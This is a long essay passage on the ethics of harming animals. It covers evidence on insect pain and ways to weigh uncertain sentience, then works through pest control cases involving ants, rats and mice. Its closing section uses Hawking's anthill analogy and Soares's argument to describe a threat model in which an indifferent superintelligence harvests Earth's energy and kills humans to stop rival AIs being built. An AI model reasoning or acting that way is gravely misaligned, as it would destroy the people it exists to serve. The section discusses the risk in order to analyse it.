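Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group, and each pair had its own colour. After a round at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

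When all four feeders held equally strong sugar, the bees took half their meals from one pair while it was cool and 30 per cent once it was hot. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed at the hot ones, though this interaction between heat and sugar was only just statistically significant by the usual test. The bees also learned to use the feeders' colours, so they were not simply recoiling when they felt the heat.

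A fixed reflex would not change with the quality of the food, so something in the bee's brain must compare the heat with the sugar. But that comparison need not involve feeling, since a short computer program could make it too. Nematode worms, which have about 300 nerve cells, also choose between conflicting goals. Gibbons and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with a capacity for pain.

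Ries, Hermanns and colleagues (2017), in *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment*, looked for something closer to a mood. They shook male fruit flies in repeated bursts for about ten hours a day and recorded how often the flies tried to climb across a gap slightly too wide for them. Over three days, climbing attempts fell from 50 to 30 per cent. The shaken flies also walked less, took longer to start courting, and stopped less often for something sweet when hungry. Injury or fatigue can't easily explain this, because the flies still escaped normally when startled. Lithium, a treatment for mood disorders, restored their climbing attempts, and the antidepressant fluoxetine helped somewhat less. Sugar helped too, including a kind that tastes sweet to flies but doesn't nourish them.

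Adamo gives a reason to doubt that such behaviour reveals a mood. Dogs given unavoidable electric shocks often stop trying to escape later ones, and researchers use this "learned helplessness" as a model of depression. A cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 nerve cells, with no brain, can behave similarly, so either the cluster can be depressed or the behaviour doesn't require any experience. Adamo also notes that learned helplessness in flies seems limited to the situation that caused it. This objection applies less well to the flies that Ries and colleagues shook, which lost interest in several unrelated activities. The drugs show that flies and humans share some brain chemistry, which would be true whether or not flies feel anything.

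In the newest of these experiments, reported in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) anaesthetised 300 black garden ants, then cut a foot off 100 of them, burned a foot on another 100 and only handled the rest. Four days later they put the survivors on a plate that grew hotter in steps. Ants with a missing foot sped up at 36°C, and uninjured ants at 38°C. In people, nerve injuries can make mild heat painful, a condition called allodynia.

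The results for the burned ants were mixed. These ants became more active at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants but sped up only at a higher one, perhaps because the burns had badly damaged their legs. Vorjans and colleagues call their findings "far from conclusive". They thought it would be unjustifiable to injure many more ants, which is partly why they tested the same ones repeatedly even though this might have affected the results. So they were already giving the ants' possible pain some weight.

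### How strong is the case against?

Adamo concludes that insects probably don't feel pain, mainly because of how their brains are wired. Studies of patients with electrodes in their brains suggest that people feel pain only when a wide network combines sensation with emotion and memory. Activity in the areas that detect harm comes a fraction of a second earlier and isn't enough by itself. Insects process harm in two main brain regions, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, which have no direct connections with each other. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain up to 170,000 internal nerve cells, but only a few hundred nerve cells carry signals out. Adamo admits that scientists know little about a third region where the signals might meet.

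This is good evidence that insects don't have pain like ours, but weaker evidence that they have none, because we don't know whether pain requires a nervous system arranged like ours. Fischer and colleagues recall that many scientists once thought only animals with a neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, could be sentient. That view lost support when researchers found a different structure in birds that seems to have a similar function.

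Some insect behaviour is hard to reconcile with pain. Insects may walk on damaged legs or keep feeding while being eaten, and injured Mormon crickets eat their own internal organs. Crump and colleagues reply that animals can suppress normal responses to injury, as wounded soldiers sometimes do when they keep fighting. That explanation seems strained for the crickets, but even if this kind of injury doesn't hurt them, they might still feel pain from heat.

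A 1984 review by Craig Eisemann and colleagues was for decades the standard case against insect pain. Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* reports that the review was wrong to say that insects lack nociceptors, and also wrong to say that they have opioid receptors, whose presence would have counted slightly in favour of pain. According to *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), Birch thinks that the focus on pain "does not serve insects well" and gives more attention to evidence about moods, working memory and attention. That evidence can also be read sceptically. Bees that get an unexpected sip of sugar become more willing to try an ambiguous signal, which looks like optimism, but *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) suggests that the sugar may simply increase their appetite.

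In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers, including Birch and Jeff Sebo, launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal. Hundreds of researchers have signed it, which shows that the idea is now respectable, but the declaration doesn't specify how probable a "realistic possibility" is. The review *Honeybee Sentience* (2025) calls the evidence "not conclusive" but proposes phasing honeybees into the European Union's rules on animal experiments. Another review, *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026), also finds no definitive proof of pain but argues that precautions are justified.

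### Three rules for acting without knowing

A rule that lets a householder ignore ants until somebody proves that they suffer would also let people ignore dogs, because nobody has proved that dogs suffer. Crump and colleagues point out that when an injured dog limps and licks its wound, pain is very likely but not formally proved. A defender of the rule could ask for strong evidence instead of proof. But how strong it needs to be should depend on the consequences of a mistake, and a householder who needlessly chooses a quicker way of killing ants loses very little.

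Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) recommends precautions in proportion to the risk. Once the evidence makes an animal's sentience a realistic possibility, people should avoid causing it gratuitous suffering. Birch would leave it to panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge which further precautions are proportionate. This approach avoids false precision and lets people act before they agree about insect minds. The legal scholar Adenitire worries that seeking measures acceptable to people with very different values will result in too little protection.

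The 2021 report used a simpler rule, that the law should treat a group of animals as sentient if there is good evidence that it meets five of the eight criteria. Fischer and colleagues stress that this is a threshold for taking precautions and doesn't imply any particular probability of sentience. They defend it by pointing out that the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, when, by their count, the evidence showed that birds met only three criteria. Flies and cockroaches now meet six. Anyone who approves of that decision will find it hard to say that five is too few. But birds are vertebrates, with brains more like ours than a fly's is, so people in 1970 had a further reason to expect them to feel pain.

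Applied strictly, this threshold would protect cockroaches but not ants. One more good experiment could bring ants over the threshold, and one may already have done so. Vorjans and colleagues cite later evidence that some insects in the same order as ants groom the exact site of a burn. It would be odd if that discovery took us from owing ants nothing to owing them full legal consideration.

Sebo avoids the jump by giving beings moral weight in proportion to the probability that they are sentient. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), he describes a rule that multiplies this probability by the moral value a being would have if it were sentient, so a being with a one per cent chance of sentience gets one per cent of that value. In *Moral circle explosion* (2022), he notes that humans affect more and more beings who might matter, through farming and deforestation and by creating new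 animals and AI systems. The rule can be applied to any of these beings, but nobody knows the probabilities and moral values it requires.

### Spraying one nest

The earlier formula for weighing benefits and harms, B > wH, assumed one victim that could certainly suffer. To allow for doubt and for numbers, let p be the probability that the animals are sentient and n the number affected. Someone who follows Sebo's rule goes ahead only if

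B > p × w × n × H

Suppose the householder finds a nest of 5,000 ants under the kitchen step and can kill them all with a fast-acting spray. Let the benefit be 9 and the harm to each ant be 8, as with the quick mousetrap. The spray is then justified only if 9 is more than p × w × 40,000. The table gives the value of p × w × 40,000 for different guesses at p and w.

| Probability of sentience p | w = 0.0001 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.01 | w = 1 |
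|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |

Spraying comes out as justified in six of the twelve cases and wrong in the rest. The largest figure is 500,000 times the smallest, mostly because w varies by a factor of 10,000 in the table, while p varies by a factor of only 50. More research on ants could narrow p, and perhaps H, but no experiment can show how much an ant's pain should count compared with a similar pain in a person.

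People can easily count the same doubt more than once. An ant's tiny brain is a reason to think the ant is less likely to feel anything, which lowers p. If the ant does feel pain, that pain may be faint, which lowers H. Someone who also lowers w because "it's only an ant" needs a further reason, such as Kagan's view that beings with lesser mental capacities have lower moral status.

The choice of method depends much less on these guesses. Suppose the householder could use a slow bait instead, with the figures for the slow mousetrap (a benefit of 10 and a harm of 40 to each ant). The spray is better whenever p × w × n is more than 1/32, which for 5,000 ants means that p × w must be more than 1/160,000. It passes that mark in eleven of the twelve cases in the table. A householder who can't tell whether to kill the ants can therefore still be fairly confident about preferring a quick death to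 a slow one. (This assumes that the spray really is quicker, which depends on the product.)

### Would insects outweigh everything else?

A large enough number of beings can make up for a very small chance that they are sentient and a very small weight given to each one's well-being. Knutsson (2015), in *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects*, quotes a calculation by Oscar Horta, who starts from an estimate of at least 10¹⁸ insects in the world. If the chance that they are sentient is one in a hundred, and a mammal's well-being counts 10,000 times as much as an insect's, concern for insects should still count as much as concern for 10¹² mammals.

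In a conversation with the philosopher Michael Huemer, transcribed in *Ethics and Insecticide*, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein concludes that if the sum is right, how we treat bugs looks like the most important thing in the world. He cites a rough calculation by the writer Brian Tomasik that a dollar given to GiveWell, which funds charities that save human lives, reduces the number of insects alive at any time by about 14,000, because people who survive take up land where insects would have lived. So the decision whether to save children might depend on a calculation about ants.

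Huemer replies that we need to count only the insects we affect. That is true, and it helps with the nest, since 5,000 is far less than 10¹⁸. But it doesn't help with farming or with Tomasik's figure, which is about insects we do affect.

A better reply is that for many of these effects, we don't know whether having fewer insects would be good or bad. Preventing insects from existing might be a benefit if most have short lives that contain more suffering than pleasure, but it is a loss if their lives are mostly good. The total effect could then be enormous and either good or bad, which gives a donor little reason to change plans. This reply doesn't apply to the pain of dying from poison, which is clearly bad if it exists.

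Horta's one in a hundred can also mislead, because it is the chance that insects suffer, not the share of insects that do. If a single fact about insect brains settles the matter, there is a 99 per cent chance that no insect suffers and that every sacrifice for their sake helps nobody. Multiplying by the probability treats this gamble as equal to helping a hundredth as many animals for certain, and someone may reasonably prefer the certain help. That preference could justify giving insects less than their expected weight, but it wouldn't justify giving them none. An unlikely harm can still be worth guarding against, which is why people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down.

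Another response is to stop adding up harms to different individuals. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch, 2026) explores an ethic based on Gandhi's idea of *ahimsa*, or non-violence. Under this ethic, insects have a right not to be harmed, with exceptions for people who must harm them to carry out a duty of care, such as protecting a family from malaria. *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (Pepper, 2026) quotes Birch's remark that on this view "numbers have no role". People may kill a million mosquitoes if that is necessary to protect the family, but they may not kill more than they need to.

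Pepper objects that the same reasoning would let a parent kill a million children to save their own. She prefers to say that insects' rights can conflict with ours and that ours sometimes override theirs. This avoids the conclusion about the children but brings back the question of how many insects one person's health can outweigh, which Birch's exception was meant to avoid. *Ethics for a tragic world* (2026) adds that an ethic built on individual duties of care leaves no room for large-scale efforts to help insects.

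People can care about insects without relying on these totals. *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird* rejects the idea that such concern is a wild gamble on enormous numbers. If one ant can suffer, the reason not to torment it would be the same even if it were the last ant alive.

### Is one insect too small to plan for?

In *Ethical obligations toward insect pests*, Draney (1997) argues that pest control can't take account of an individual insect's rights, because in practice we can't grant it more than "infinitesimal" moral significance. Our obligations begin instead with populations, which people may control or even eliminate if the harm they do to humans is great enough compared with their ecological value. Draney holds that a species has a right to continue to exist, though people may limit its numbers.

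"Infinitesimal" could mean two things. If an insect's significance is very small but above zero, 5,000 insects have 5,000 times as much, which is enough to forbid the spray in half the cases in the table. If it is smaller than any positive number, no number of insects can add up to a significant amount. But this second meaning is close to saying that individual insects don't matter, which needs an argument about insects, not about the difficulties of planning.

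Draney's claim is partly right as a point about planning, because a farmer can't consider each aphid in a field. But he doesn't have to, since he decides how to treat all of them when he picks a product. Rules on killing livestock work the same way, since they specify a method and don't require anyone to assess each chicken.

Species and populations may well deserve protection, for their ecological value among other reasons. But a species can't feel pain, so protecting one is a different concern from whether the ants under the step suffer. Black garden ants are common, and spraying one nest doesn't endanger the species, so Draney's approach gives the householder no reason to prefer a quick poison to a slow one.

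### A duty nobody could keep

Mary Anne Warren argues that if small invertebrates are sentient, equal consideration of interests would forbid growing crops, unless human lives and happiness are worth millions of times more than theirs. Knutsson quotes her point that ploughing and harvesting a single field is bound to kill or injure enormous numbers of spiders, insects, slugs and worms. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, the economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument against the case for ethical vegetarianism. He says that if bugs feel pain and animal pain matters as much as vegetarians think, driving a car or building a house would be monstrous.

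Arguments of this kind can show that a duty is too heavy to be binding, but not that insects feel nothing or that their pain doesn't matter. In *Killing the ants* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a world where humans believe they are the only sentient creatures. Then someone invents a microscope and discovers that a thin slime on every surface is a civilisation, with art, language and nervous systems more complex than ours. People have been crushing it whenever they danced on the grass. Taking the slime seriously would be very inconvenient, but that isn't evidence about what it can feel.

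When ants invaded the house he shared, Carlsmith was tempted to reason that killing them must be fine, because he already killed insects whenever he drove or walked on grass and nobody was going to tell him to stop. The thought relieved him. He suspects that people welcome proof that a duty is impossible when they see the duty as a demand from outside, and regret it when they care about what the duty protects.

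A duty may still rule out many acts even if people can't fully keep it. The philosopher Bernard Rollin, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks that harming even an insect requires a reason, but that the risk of disease is often a good reason to swat a fly. Pepper's standard is stricter. She accepts that people may sometimes kill insects to protect health or crops, but not just because they find them a nuisance. If ants matter as much as she believes, a householder who just dislikes seeing them on the step should seal the gap and leave the nest alone.

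Carlsmith's household put up with the ants for weeks. The housemates sealed up food, and his girlfriend tried red pepper, which the ants walked straight through. When there were hundreds in one bathroom and others in the beds, the household put out a sweet liquid laced with borax, which ants carry back to poison the colony. They had discussed how slowly the poison works. Crushing the ants might have been kinder, but it would have taken longer and probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

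Afterwards Carlsmith said, in passing, something like "may we be forgiven", and his girlfriend answered seriously that they would not be. He realised that he had been hoping some moral authority would excuse him, without facing what he was doing. He had agreed to a plan, somebody else had set out the bait, and most of the ants had died out of sight. He thinks that "if you kill something, look it in the eyes as you do", but he still doesn't know whether the decision was right.

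Paying attention to ants as they die doesn't make the poison less harmful. Hurn and Badman-King (2026), in *The ‘insect challenge’*, criticise Birch's ethic for resembling a justification of harm more than an attempt to reduce it, and solemn attention to dying ants could have the same fault. Carlsmith is also wary of this, and distrusts "feeling bad" when it is a performance. But someone who never looks cannot notice that the bait takes days to work or that a line of dead ants had been heading for an open jar of honey. Knutsson argues that a decent person is attentive to small animals and cautious with them because they might be sentient. Such a person would close the jar and fill the crack before the ants arrived next spring.

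## When may the powerful harm beings that do count?

Adult humans have full moral status if anything does, yet it is sometimes permissible to kill one. Someone attacked with a knife may kill the attacker if nothing less will stop him. So even if rats matter morally, people may sometimes be allowed to kill them, but they need a better justification than that the animal is only a rat.

### Defence against an innocent threat

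Philosophers call a being that endangers others through no fault of its own an innocent threat. Examples include a sleepwalker with an axe and a rat that carries disease. Many philosophers think people may defend themselves against innocent threats if no less harmful method would work (necessity) and the harm they do is not too great relative to the harm they prevent (proportionality). Burning a mouse alive to stop it eating a biscuit would be disproportionate, even if nothing else would stop it.

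Nussbaum defends some killing of rats in this way. Delon quotes her view that it can count as self-defence, but that people must first try the equivalent of retreating from an attacker, such as contraception. He reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

1. Killing a sentient animal thwarts its striving, which is wrong unless something justifies it.
2. Rats are sentient, so killing them needs a justification.
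3. People may kill a sentient animal to protect their interests if it significantly threatens them and there is no alternative.
4. Rats sometimes pose such a threat, and sometimes there is no alternative.
5. So people may sometimes kill rats.

Delon thinks self-defence excuses very little of what people do to rats. Lethal self-defence normally requires a threat to someone's life or bodily safety, and most rats would rather keep away from us. Killing them also often fails to remove the threat, in which case it can't be necessary for anyone's protection. Survivors breed faster after a cull, rats evolve resistance to poison, and breaking up a colony can spread disease.

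Delon adds that people who cause the danger, for instance by leaving rubbish where rats can reach it, may forfeit their right to self-defence. That seems too strong if someone's life is at stake. A man who carelessly wakes a dangerous dog may still defend himself against it. But his milder claim, that such people must meet a higher standard, is plausible. The man should at least accept a torn coat if that would spare the dog's life.

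Self-defence is also a poor justification for killing rats in large numbers. Suppose one rat in a hundred would eventually make somebody ill, and nobody can tell which. Killing all hundred means killing 99 that were no danger to anyone's health. Self-defence would not normally justify doing that to people.

Most pest control protects food, wiring and comfort, not lives. Nobody may kill a person for spoiling a sack of flour, except perhaps where others would starve. Someone who thinks a farmer may kill a rat for doing so must therefore believe that the rat loses less by dying, or that humans have priority even when the losses are similar. Nussbaum believes the rat loses less. She thinks death harms a rat by cutting short its projects, but less than it harms a healthy dog, because a rat has fewer interests to frustrate. That may justify killing a rat where killing a dog would be wrong, but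 it doesn't justify killing the rat slowly, because having few projects doesn't reduce its pain.

### Warren and Simmons

In *Moral Status* (1997), Mary Anne Warren argues that people can't treat animals as equals even if they want to. Her main example is rodents. People can tolerate a few rats in a granary, but complete tolerance would often end in disaster, and there may be too many rats to trap and release. She thinks a moral theory is unacceptable if following it would severely endanger human life and health.

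Warren denies that killing rats is self-defence, because they endanger us by where they live and what they carry rather than by an immediate attack. She argues that if human neighbours endangered us in the same way, we would have to talk to them, find a mediator or go to court, but we may kill rats because we can't reason with them. She concludes that animals' rights are weaker than ours. Her "anti-cruelty principle" still forbids causing sentient beings suffering or death unless there is no other feasible and legitimate way to meet important human or ecological needs.

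Simmons (2007), in *A Critique of Mary Anne Warren's Weak Animal Rights View*, replies that Warren should compare rats with humans we can't reason with either. He imagines a man who has jumped into another dimension, where his existence alone will eventually cause a disaster in ours. We can't send him a message, and we can save ourselves only by destroying the dimension he is in. Simmons thinks we may do so, even though the man has full human rights. If he is right, being permitted to kill a being in such circumstances doesn't show that it has weaker rights.

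He also denies that a threat must be immediate. Nobody can see the moment a rat passes on an infection, so waiting for it would leave us acting too late. But he allows killing only where the risk is high and nothing less harmful would protect us.

This leaves Warren with a dilemma. If killing the rats is the only protection, it is self-defence and would be permissible against humans too. If there is another way, such as trapping them all alive or moving house, she has to explain why avoiding the inconvenience matters more than the rats' lives. Simmons says she hasn't done so. He adds that Warren often allows killing animals for food or sport, which self-defence can't justify because those animals threaten nobody.

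The case of Mary Mallon suggests that most people would accept far more inconvenience for a human than for a rat. Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill herself. The authorities confined her, released her when she promised to stop cooking, and confined her again when she broke the promise. The city paid to keep her in isolation for about 26 years, which no city would do for a rat. This fits Warren's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the difference in treatment is justified. To show that, she would need an argument about what rats are like or what they lose by dying, and the difficulty of reasoning with them doesn't provide one.

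### Borrowing the rules for laboratories

A company developing rat poison has to test it on rats. According to *Dilemmas in the Management of Liminal Rodents*, researchers watch the laboratory rats for signs of pain and must step in, for example by killing them humanely, to prevent unnecessary suffering. Nobody steps in for a rat that eats the same poison in a cellar.

*The ethics of rodent control* presents two ways to remove this inconsistency. People could give up the standards for experiments, or they could also apply them to pest control. If they applied them, control methods should not cause intense pain, any discomfort should be short, and a rodent that escapes should still be able to live a natural life. Effectiveness would no longer take priority over everything else.

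European law already sets such standards for the roughly 12 million animals that researchers in the EU use each year. As *No Pain, No Gain* explains, researchers must replace animals where they can, use as few as possible and refine their procedures to reduce suffering. They must also show that the expected benefits justify the harm. In pest control, replacement would mean prevention, reduction would mean killing fewer animals, and refinement would mean choosing the method that hurts least.

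van Gerwen, Nieuwland and Meijboom (2021), in *What if we lack a licence to kill*, object that these standards assume from the start that people may override an animal's interests for a good enough reason. Many people think one rat is already too many, so they will nearly always find the reason good enough. Killing remains the default, and nobody has to think of anything better. *Eek! a rat!* (2021) argues that people should first make sure they owe rats genuine moral consideration and only then use such tools. Someone who gives a rat's interests no weight can fill in the harm-benefit form correctly and approve any method.

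The trio therefore imagine a society that no longer permits people to kill rats. They borrow Donaldson and Kymlicka's idea that rats are denizens, residents with fewer entitlements than citizens but with a right to live. People would still keep rats out of hospitals, supermarkets and food stores. They would leave them alone elsewhere, perhaps at waste sites, where rats could eat what we throw away. People would mark the boundaries in a way rats can understand, by removing food and shelter.

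This exercise is useful because it makes people look for other solutions before they use poison. But van Gerwen and colleagues don't explain what a hospital should do about mice already inside that nobody can catch alive.

Experiments and pest control also differ in the threat the animal poses. Any threat from a laboratory rat exists only because a researcher caged it, so harming it can never be self-defence. A rat in a grain store may be a real danger. One would therefore expect stricter rules for experiments than for pest control, but not so much stricter that pest controllers may routinely kill rats in ways forbidden in laboratories.

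### Seven tests

*Wildlife in U.S. Cities* found no agreed approach to controlling urban wildlife, and thought there was unlikely to be one soon. The best-known attempt is by Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues (2017), in *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control*, which came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts. Macdonald describes the principles as steps, and they can serve as a series of questions:

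1. Could people solve the problem by changing what they do themselves?
2. Is there evidence that the animals are doing significant harm to people, property, livelihoods, ecosystems or other animals?
3. Does the plan have a clear and achievable goal, and will someone measure the results?
4. Will it predictably do the least harm to the welfare of the fewest animals?
5. Does it reflect the community's values as well as scientific and practical information?
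6. Is it part of a long-term plan?
7. Does it rest on the facts of the case, and not on a label such as "pest"?

The second question is more permissive than self-defence because it accepts significant damage to property as a justification. The principles also don't specify how much damage is significant. In *Rethinking Rodent Control*, van Gerwen (2025) argues that pest controllers should agree a threshold with each client before acting, based on measurable risks. She says the threshold now often depends simply on how many animals people will tolerate. Measuring the risks would help, but it can't determine how much spoiled food justifies killing an animal.

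She also combines the principles with integrated pest management, a system that puts prevention first, then mechanical methods such as traps, and poison last. The Netherlands has required this for rodent control since 2023. The public there may no longer use anticoagulant poisons against rats and mice, and licensed professionals may use them only if the other methods fail or there is an acute health risk.

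### Delon's rat problem

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that justice should secure for each sentient animal, including life, health, play and the company of others. Delon thinks rats clearly qualify for all ten, since they solve problems, live in groups and thrive almost anywhere. But infestations damage human capabilities on the same list, such as health and control over one's surroundings. There may be billions of rats, and securing both their capabilities and ours looks impossible.

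Delon finds that Nussbaum hesitates about rats. She prefers sterilisation to killing and warns against exterminating animals just because they frighten us. Yet she also writes that "killing rats does not seem to be a heinous moral evil" and that it may often be the least bad option. She thinks it would be nice to ship them to a community of their own. Delon doesn't think Nussbaum's theory can make an exception for rats, since it bases what animals are due on their striving and not on how welcome they are.

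The conflict can be understood as a tragedy. Nussbaum distinguishes the "obvious question", which option has the best balance of benefits and harms, from the "tragic question", whether any option is free of serious wrong. When none is, whoever chooses should acknowledge the wrong and look for ways to keep anyone from facing the same choice again. This is better than only weighing benefits against harms, because city officials who regret poisoning rats have a reason to look for an alternative.

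Delon agrees with that aim but resists calling the rat problem tragic. People who think the conflict is inevitable may regret each round of poisoning and still order the next. He thinks they have overlooked the ordinary question of why the rats are coming, and often the reason is that the bins don't close.

So he would begin with rat-proof bins, underground containers in place of open skips, fines for restaurants that leave waste out, and subsidies for better equipment. Streets would be cleaner, and he expects the rats to live further away, probably in smaller numbers. Repairing pipes and walls would also remove nesting places, which would protect children's health and make it unnecessary to kill the rats.

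This is a little optimistic. Delon himself cites evidence that rats don't travel far, so some would probably go hungry when the bins closed. He accepts that existing populations may need other measures, including birth control, which interferes with a capability but leaves the animal alive. He describes a compromise in Newton, Massachusetts, which combined better waste storage, stricter rodent-proofing of new buildings and a contraceptive bait indoors with gassing burrows outdoors. The gas still kills rats, but Delon argues that the compromise does much less harm than the usual methods, and that a city relying on contraception alone might find it too slow and go back to poison.

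### Who pays for prevention?

A serious objection to relying on prevention is that a new drain costs far more than a box of poison, and poor districts tend to have both the most rats and the least money. Delon attributes their infestations to ageing buildings, negligent landlords and a lack of public investment. He also describes "infrastructure lock-in", where replacing a city's existing sewers and waste system would cost so much that the city keeps paying for repairs and extermination instead. Those payments use up money that could have gone towards rebuilding.

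He thinks pest control firms help to keep this going, since they earn more when rats return. But the 129 pest controllers in the Dutch survey estimated, on average, that prevention alone could solve 63 per cent of the nuisance. They considered town councils among the clients less willing to pay for prevention. Their estimate is an opinion, and it leaves more than a third of the problem unsolved, but people determined to sell poison would probably have given a lower figure.

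The cost of preventing infestations affects who has the duty to do it more than whether the duty exists. A tenant can't rebuild a sewer or repair the landlord's wall, and she didn't cause the infestation. If she has sealed away her food and mice still run over her baby's cot, a good snap trap may be the least harmful protection she can afford. The landlord doesn't have the same excuse if he could have repaired the wall. A city that has paid for poison every year for decades can't easily claim that it had no money for bins.

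Better bins and solid walls also benefit the tenants, who would have a claim to them even if rats felt nothing. So a council doesn't have to take money from poor people to spend it on rats. It may still have to choose between new drains and a clinic, and the clinic should probably come first if it would save lives.

### A restaurant with mice

Suppose a restaurant has about a dozen mice, and three more come in every month through a gap around a pipe. The owner can put down poison, set snap traps or seal the building. Sealing also requires a month of trapping, because mice shut inside would slowly starve. The table gives invented costs and numbers.

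| Option | Cost over one year | Mice killed in one year | Cost over two years | Mice killed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison at $100 a month | $1,200 | 48 | $2,400 | 84 |
| Snap traps at $120 a month | $1,440 | 48 | $2,880 | 84 |
| Sealing for $2,000, plus a month of traps | $2,120 | 12 | $2,120 | 12 |

The owner should start with what the restaurant is doing. If staff leave flour open and bins uncovered overnight, changing that costs almost nothing, and until they do, nobody can say that killing is necessary. The owner should then look for evidence of harm. Droppings on a worktop are a risk to customers, but a mouse seen once in the yard is not. A camera can show whether there are mice. Van Gerwen points out that pest controllers sometimes use snap traps just to find this out, which kills mice before anyone has shown that they are a problem.

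If the goal is a month without fresh droppings, poison is poorly suited to it. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* (Fisher, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports that in four studies of wild-caught house mice that ate brodifacoum, a common anticoagulant, the average time to death ranged from 5.5 to 9.9 days. For at least part of that time, a poisoned mouse can keep running across the worktop.

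Sealing harms the fewest animals. Snap traps kill as many mice as poison, but good ones usually kill much faster. Sweden requires official approval for traps, which helps buyers avoid bad ones. On these figures, traps cost $5 more per mouse than poison over the first year. An owner who won't pay that to spare a mouse days of internal bleeding gives its pain very little weight.

The owner can't tolerate the mice, because customers' health has priority and the owner must obey hygiene law. But sealing the gap protects customers at least as well as poison does, so their priority is no reason to prefer poison. If necessary, the restaurant could close for a day while a builder fills the gap, which is roughly equivalent to retreating from an attacker.

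Sealing also suits a long-term plan, and it becomes cheaper than poison after 22 months. An owner whose lease ends in a year would pay $920 more for sealing than for poison, or about $26 for each mouse spared. That might be too much for a struggling business, which could reasonably use traps and ask the landlord to pay for the wall. To check whether the animals' label is affecting the decision, the owner could ask whether the plan would be the same for hamsters escaped from the flat upstairs. Hamsters would still have to leave the kitchen, but hardly anyone would poison them.

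Poison remains a possible last resort, for example if the mice are in a shared wall that nobody can open, traps have failed and people are at serious risk. Dutch law treats it in roughly the same way.

### Poisoning a city and clearing an island

A city that poisons its rats has to do so again when the survivors breed or others move in. Fisher and colleagues call this the "rolling toll". On an island, people can sometimes kill every rat once and keep new ones from landing. People have eradicated rodents from islands nearly 600 times, mostly by using the poison brodifacoum on uninhabited islands, and the reported success rate is about 90 per cent.

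When people kill off rodents on islands, they usually do it to save native animals. Islands hold about 40 per cent of all threatened species, and ships have carried rodents to at least 85 per cent of the world's islands and island groups. Many island birds evolved without such predators. On some islands, mice gnaw at albatross chicks in the nest until the chicks die.

Suppose islanders already poison k rats a year, and that an eradication would kill N rats with a 90 per cent chance of success. If it failed, they would go back to poisoning k a year. Over T years, the attempt can be expected to kill fewer rats than carrying on if

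N < 0.9 × k × T

If there are 10,000 rats to kill and 2,000 are poisoned each year, that happens after about five and a half years. These figures are invented, and they leave out other animals that eat the bait or the dead rats. Still, someone who cares only about the rats could support such an eradication. Fisher and colleagues note that the welfare of poisoned rats has recently drawn more concern in debates about islands than in the decades of routine poisoning elsewhere.

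On an uninhabited island, nobody was already poisoning the rats, so eradicating them doesn't end an ongoing series of killings. The benefit to other animals has to justify the deaths. Hampton, in *Compassionate versus consequentialist conservation*, describes the traditional view in wildlife management that killing is permissible if it produces a better balance of good and bad effects on welfare than the alternatives. Killing the rats could meet that standard by sparing many generations of chicks. A rights theorist who rejects such calculations could still argue that the killing defends the chicks, but would find it harder to justify killing rats merely to preserve a species, since a species can't itself suffer.

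The rats' deaths are very bad. In one study of brodifacoum, a third of the rats became paralysed before they died, and those with partial paralysis lay conscious for an average of 11.4 hours. But the poison works partly because its symptoms are delayed. Rats quickly learn to avoid a bait that makes them ill at once, and on an island a few survivors can restore the whole population. A slow poison may therefore be necessary there, though it isn't in a restaurant, where the owner can trap a dozen mice and fill the hole they came through.

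People brought the rats to these islands, so Delon's point about responsibility applies here too. That responsibility gives people a duty to help the birds, which did nothing to cause the problem, and a reason to look for a less painful poison. It also makes carelessness hard to excuse. If the poisoning misses a breeding pair, or someone doesn't check the next boat for rats, thousands of rats will have died to protect the birds for only a few years.

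## Does our treatment of animals show how advanced AI would treat us?

People who build on an ant nest rarely have anything against ants. In 2015 a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what morals to pass on to students interested in AI. In his answer, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill because it is in the area. Hawking thought a very capable AI might likewise be dangerous without hating us, if its goals conflicted with ours.

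An AI might treat us as we treat animals whether or not a superior being would be entitled to. Hawking's comparison is a prediction, and it assumes that such an AI would be indifferent to us and that its indifference would be enough to destroy us.

### Would indifference be enough?

People are indifferent to almost all ants, and most ants come to no harm from it. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a superintelligence that did not care about us at all would harm us. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

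His first reason is that living things contain energy. He estimates, from memory, that burning everything that lives on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. The Sun holds far more energy, but an AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze and we would die, even if the AI did nothing to us directly.

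Soares also thinks we would be an obstacle to a superintelligence, because people who had built one could build another that might seriously rival it. He expects that killing us would be easier than watching us closely enough to prevent this.

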